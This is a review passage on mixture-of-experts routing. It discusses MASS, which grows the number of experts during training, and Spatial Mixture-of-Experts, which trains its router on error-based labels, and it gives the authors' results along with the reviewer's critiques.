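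### Adding experts where training needs them

Load balancing fits concepts to a fixed number of experts. Park and Park (2025), in *How Many Experts Are Enough?*, instead let the number grow during the first tenth of training. When an expert's training updates suddenly get larger and point almost at right angles to its existing weights, their method, MASS, treats it as overloaded with something new and copies the expert.

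The copy receives the full update, while the original receives only the part that agrees with its existing weights. A penalty on similarity between their router vectors encourages the two experts to attract different tokens. If switching off the latest copy doesn't make predictions worse, the method deletes that copy, and it stops adding experts after several such failures.

The right-angle test may not be very selective in a large model. It requires an absolute cosine similarity below 0.001, and for an expert with a million weights in its first layer, an update in a random direction would pass about two times in three. Selection would then depend mostly on the surge in update size.

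MASS also varies the number of experts per token. The router adds experts in order of probability until their combined probability passes a set threshold, so a token uses few experts when one has a high probability. The method's description includes no balancing loss, so it sets no minimum or maximum on how often an expert is used. A common concept could keep one heavily used expert or gain copies of it, and a rare concept could keep a rarely used expert. However, the trigger for copying experts probably favors common concepts, because a rare concept contributes few tokens to an expert's updates.

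Park and Park tested this on artificial sequences in which each token depends on an entity and a property, as "Paris" might depend on France and capital city. When the number of experts was fixed, the loss improved little beyond about 15 experts. MASS ended up with 12.4 experts on average and did as well as or better than the fixed models. But the entities in this data are equally common in the long run, so the experiment doesn't test unequal frequencies.

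They also compared the average expert use of different entities, and of different properties. The differences were near zero with a fixed number of experts and clearly larger with MASS. This comparison comes closer to measuring concepts than most of the work on new balancing rules, but it doesn't measure purity. If one expert takes entities A and B and another takes C and D, the difference between A and C is as large as possible, even though each expert handles two entities. The fixed models were trained only on prediction error, so a balancing loss can't explain why their expert use varied so little. MASS changed both the number of experts and how tokens are assigned to them, so it's hard to say which change separated the entities.

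On real tasks the gains are modest. Park and Park fine-tuned a language model on five text-classification tasks, where MASS had the best average accuracy and grew to between 9.5 and 12.7 experts depending on the task, with about three active per token. On image tests with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, it averaged 72.8%, the same as a fixed model with six experts. A fixed number of experts can therefore do as well if it is chosen correctly, and the benefit of MASS is mostly in avoiding the search for that number. Park and Park limit growth to the first tenth of training, partly to keep the extra computation small.

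### Judging a router by its errors

An older design trains the router on errors and does not use load. *Spatial Mixture-of-Experts* (Dryden and Hoefler, 2022) studies data on a fixed grid, such as weather maps, where each position always represents the same place. Its router is a table with one learned score for each expert at each location, so the choice of expert depends on the location and not on the current input. Training this table in the usual way rarely changed the initial choices of expert.

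They trained it with labels derived from the training signal. The chosen expert counts as wrong if the error at its location is among the largest in the layer, and as right otherwise. With three experts and one chosen per location, a right choice sets the targets to 1 for that expert and 0 for the others. A wrong choice sets them to 0 for that expert and ½ for each of the others, because nothing indicates which of them would have been better. They also shrank the updates to an expert at locations where it was the wrong choice, so that it wouldn't learn from locations that would probably go to other experts.

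Dryden and Hoefler found that this loss removed the need for the extra losses that other mixtures use to prevent collapse. The rule ignores how much of the map an expert covers, so in principle an expert can keep a small region, such as a few islands in an ocean, as long as its errors there are low. But the rule marks a fixed fraction of choices as wrong at each step, so an expert could lose a region that is hard to predict even if no other expert would do better there.

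The researchers tested the layer on simulated heat spreading across a map whose regions conduct heat at different rates. It predicted every point to within 1% of the true value, compared with 91.3% of points for an ordinary convolution and 93.8% for an earlier mixture of experts for images. It also recovered the correct regions and the correct rule for each, which is direct evidence that its experts were pure. The researchers could check this because they had drawn the regions themselves.

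The design used more computation than necessary because the implementation ran every expert at every location and then discarded most of the results. The table of locations is a bigger obstacle for language. The tenth token of one document is unrelated to the tenth token of another, so a language model would need a router that reads the token and learns from its errors without a fixed map to store the answers.
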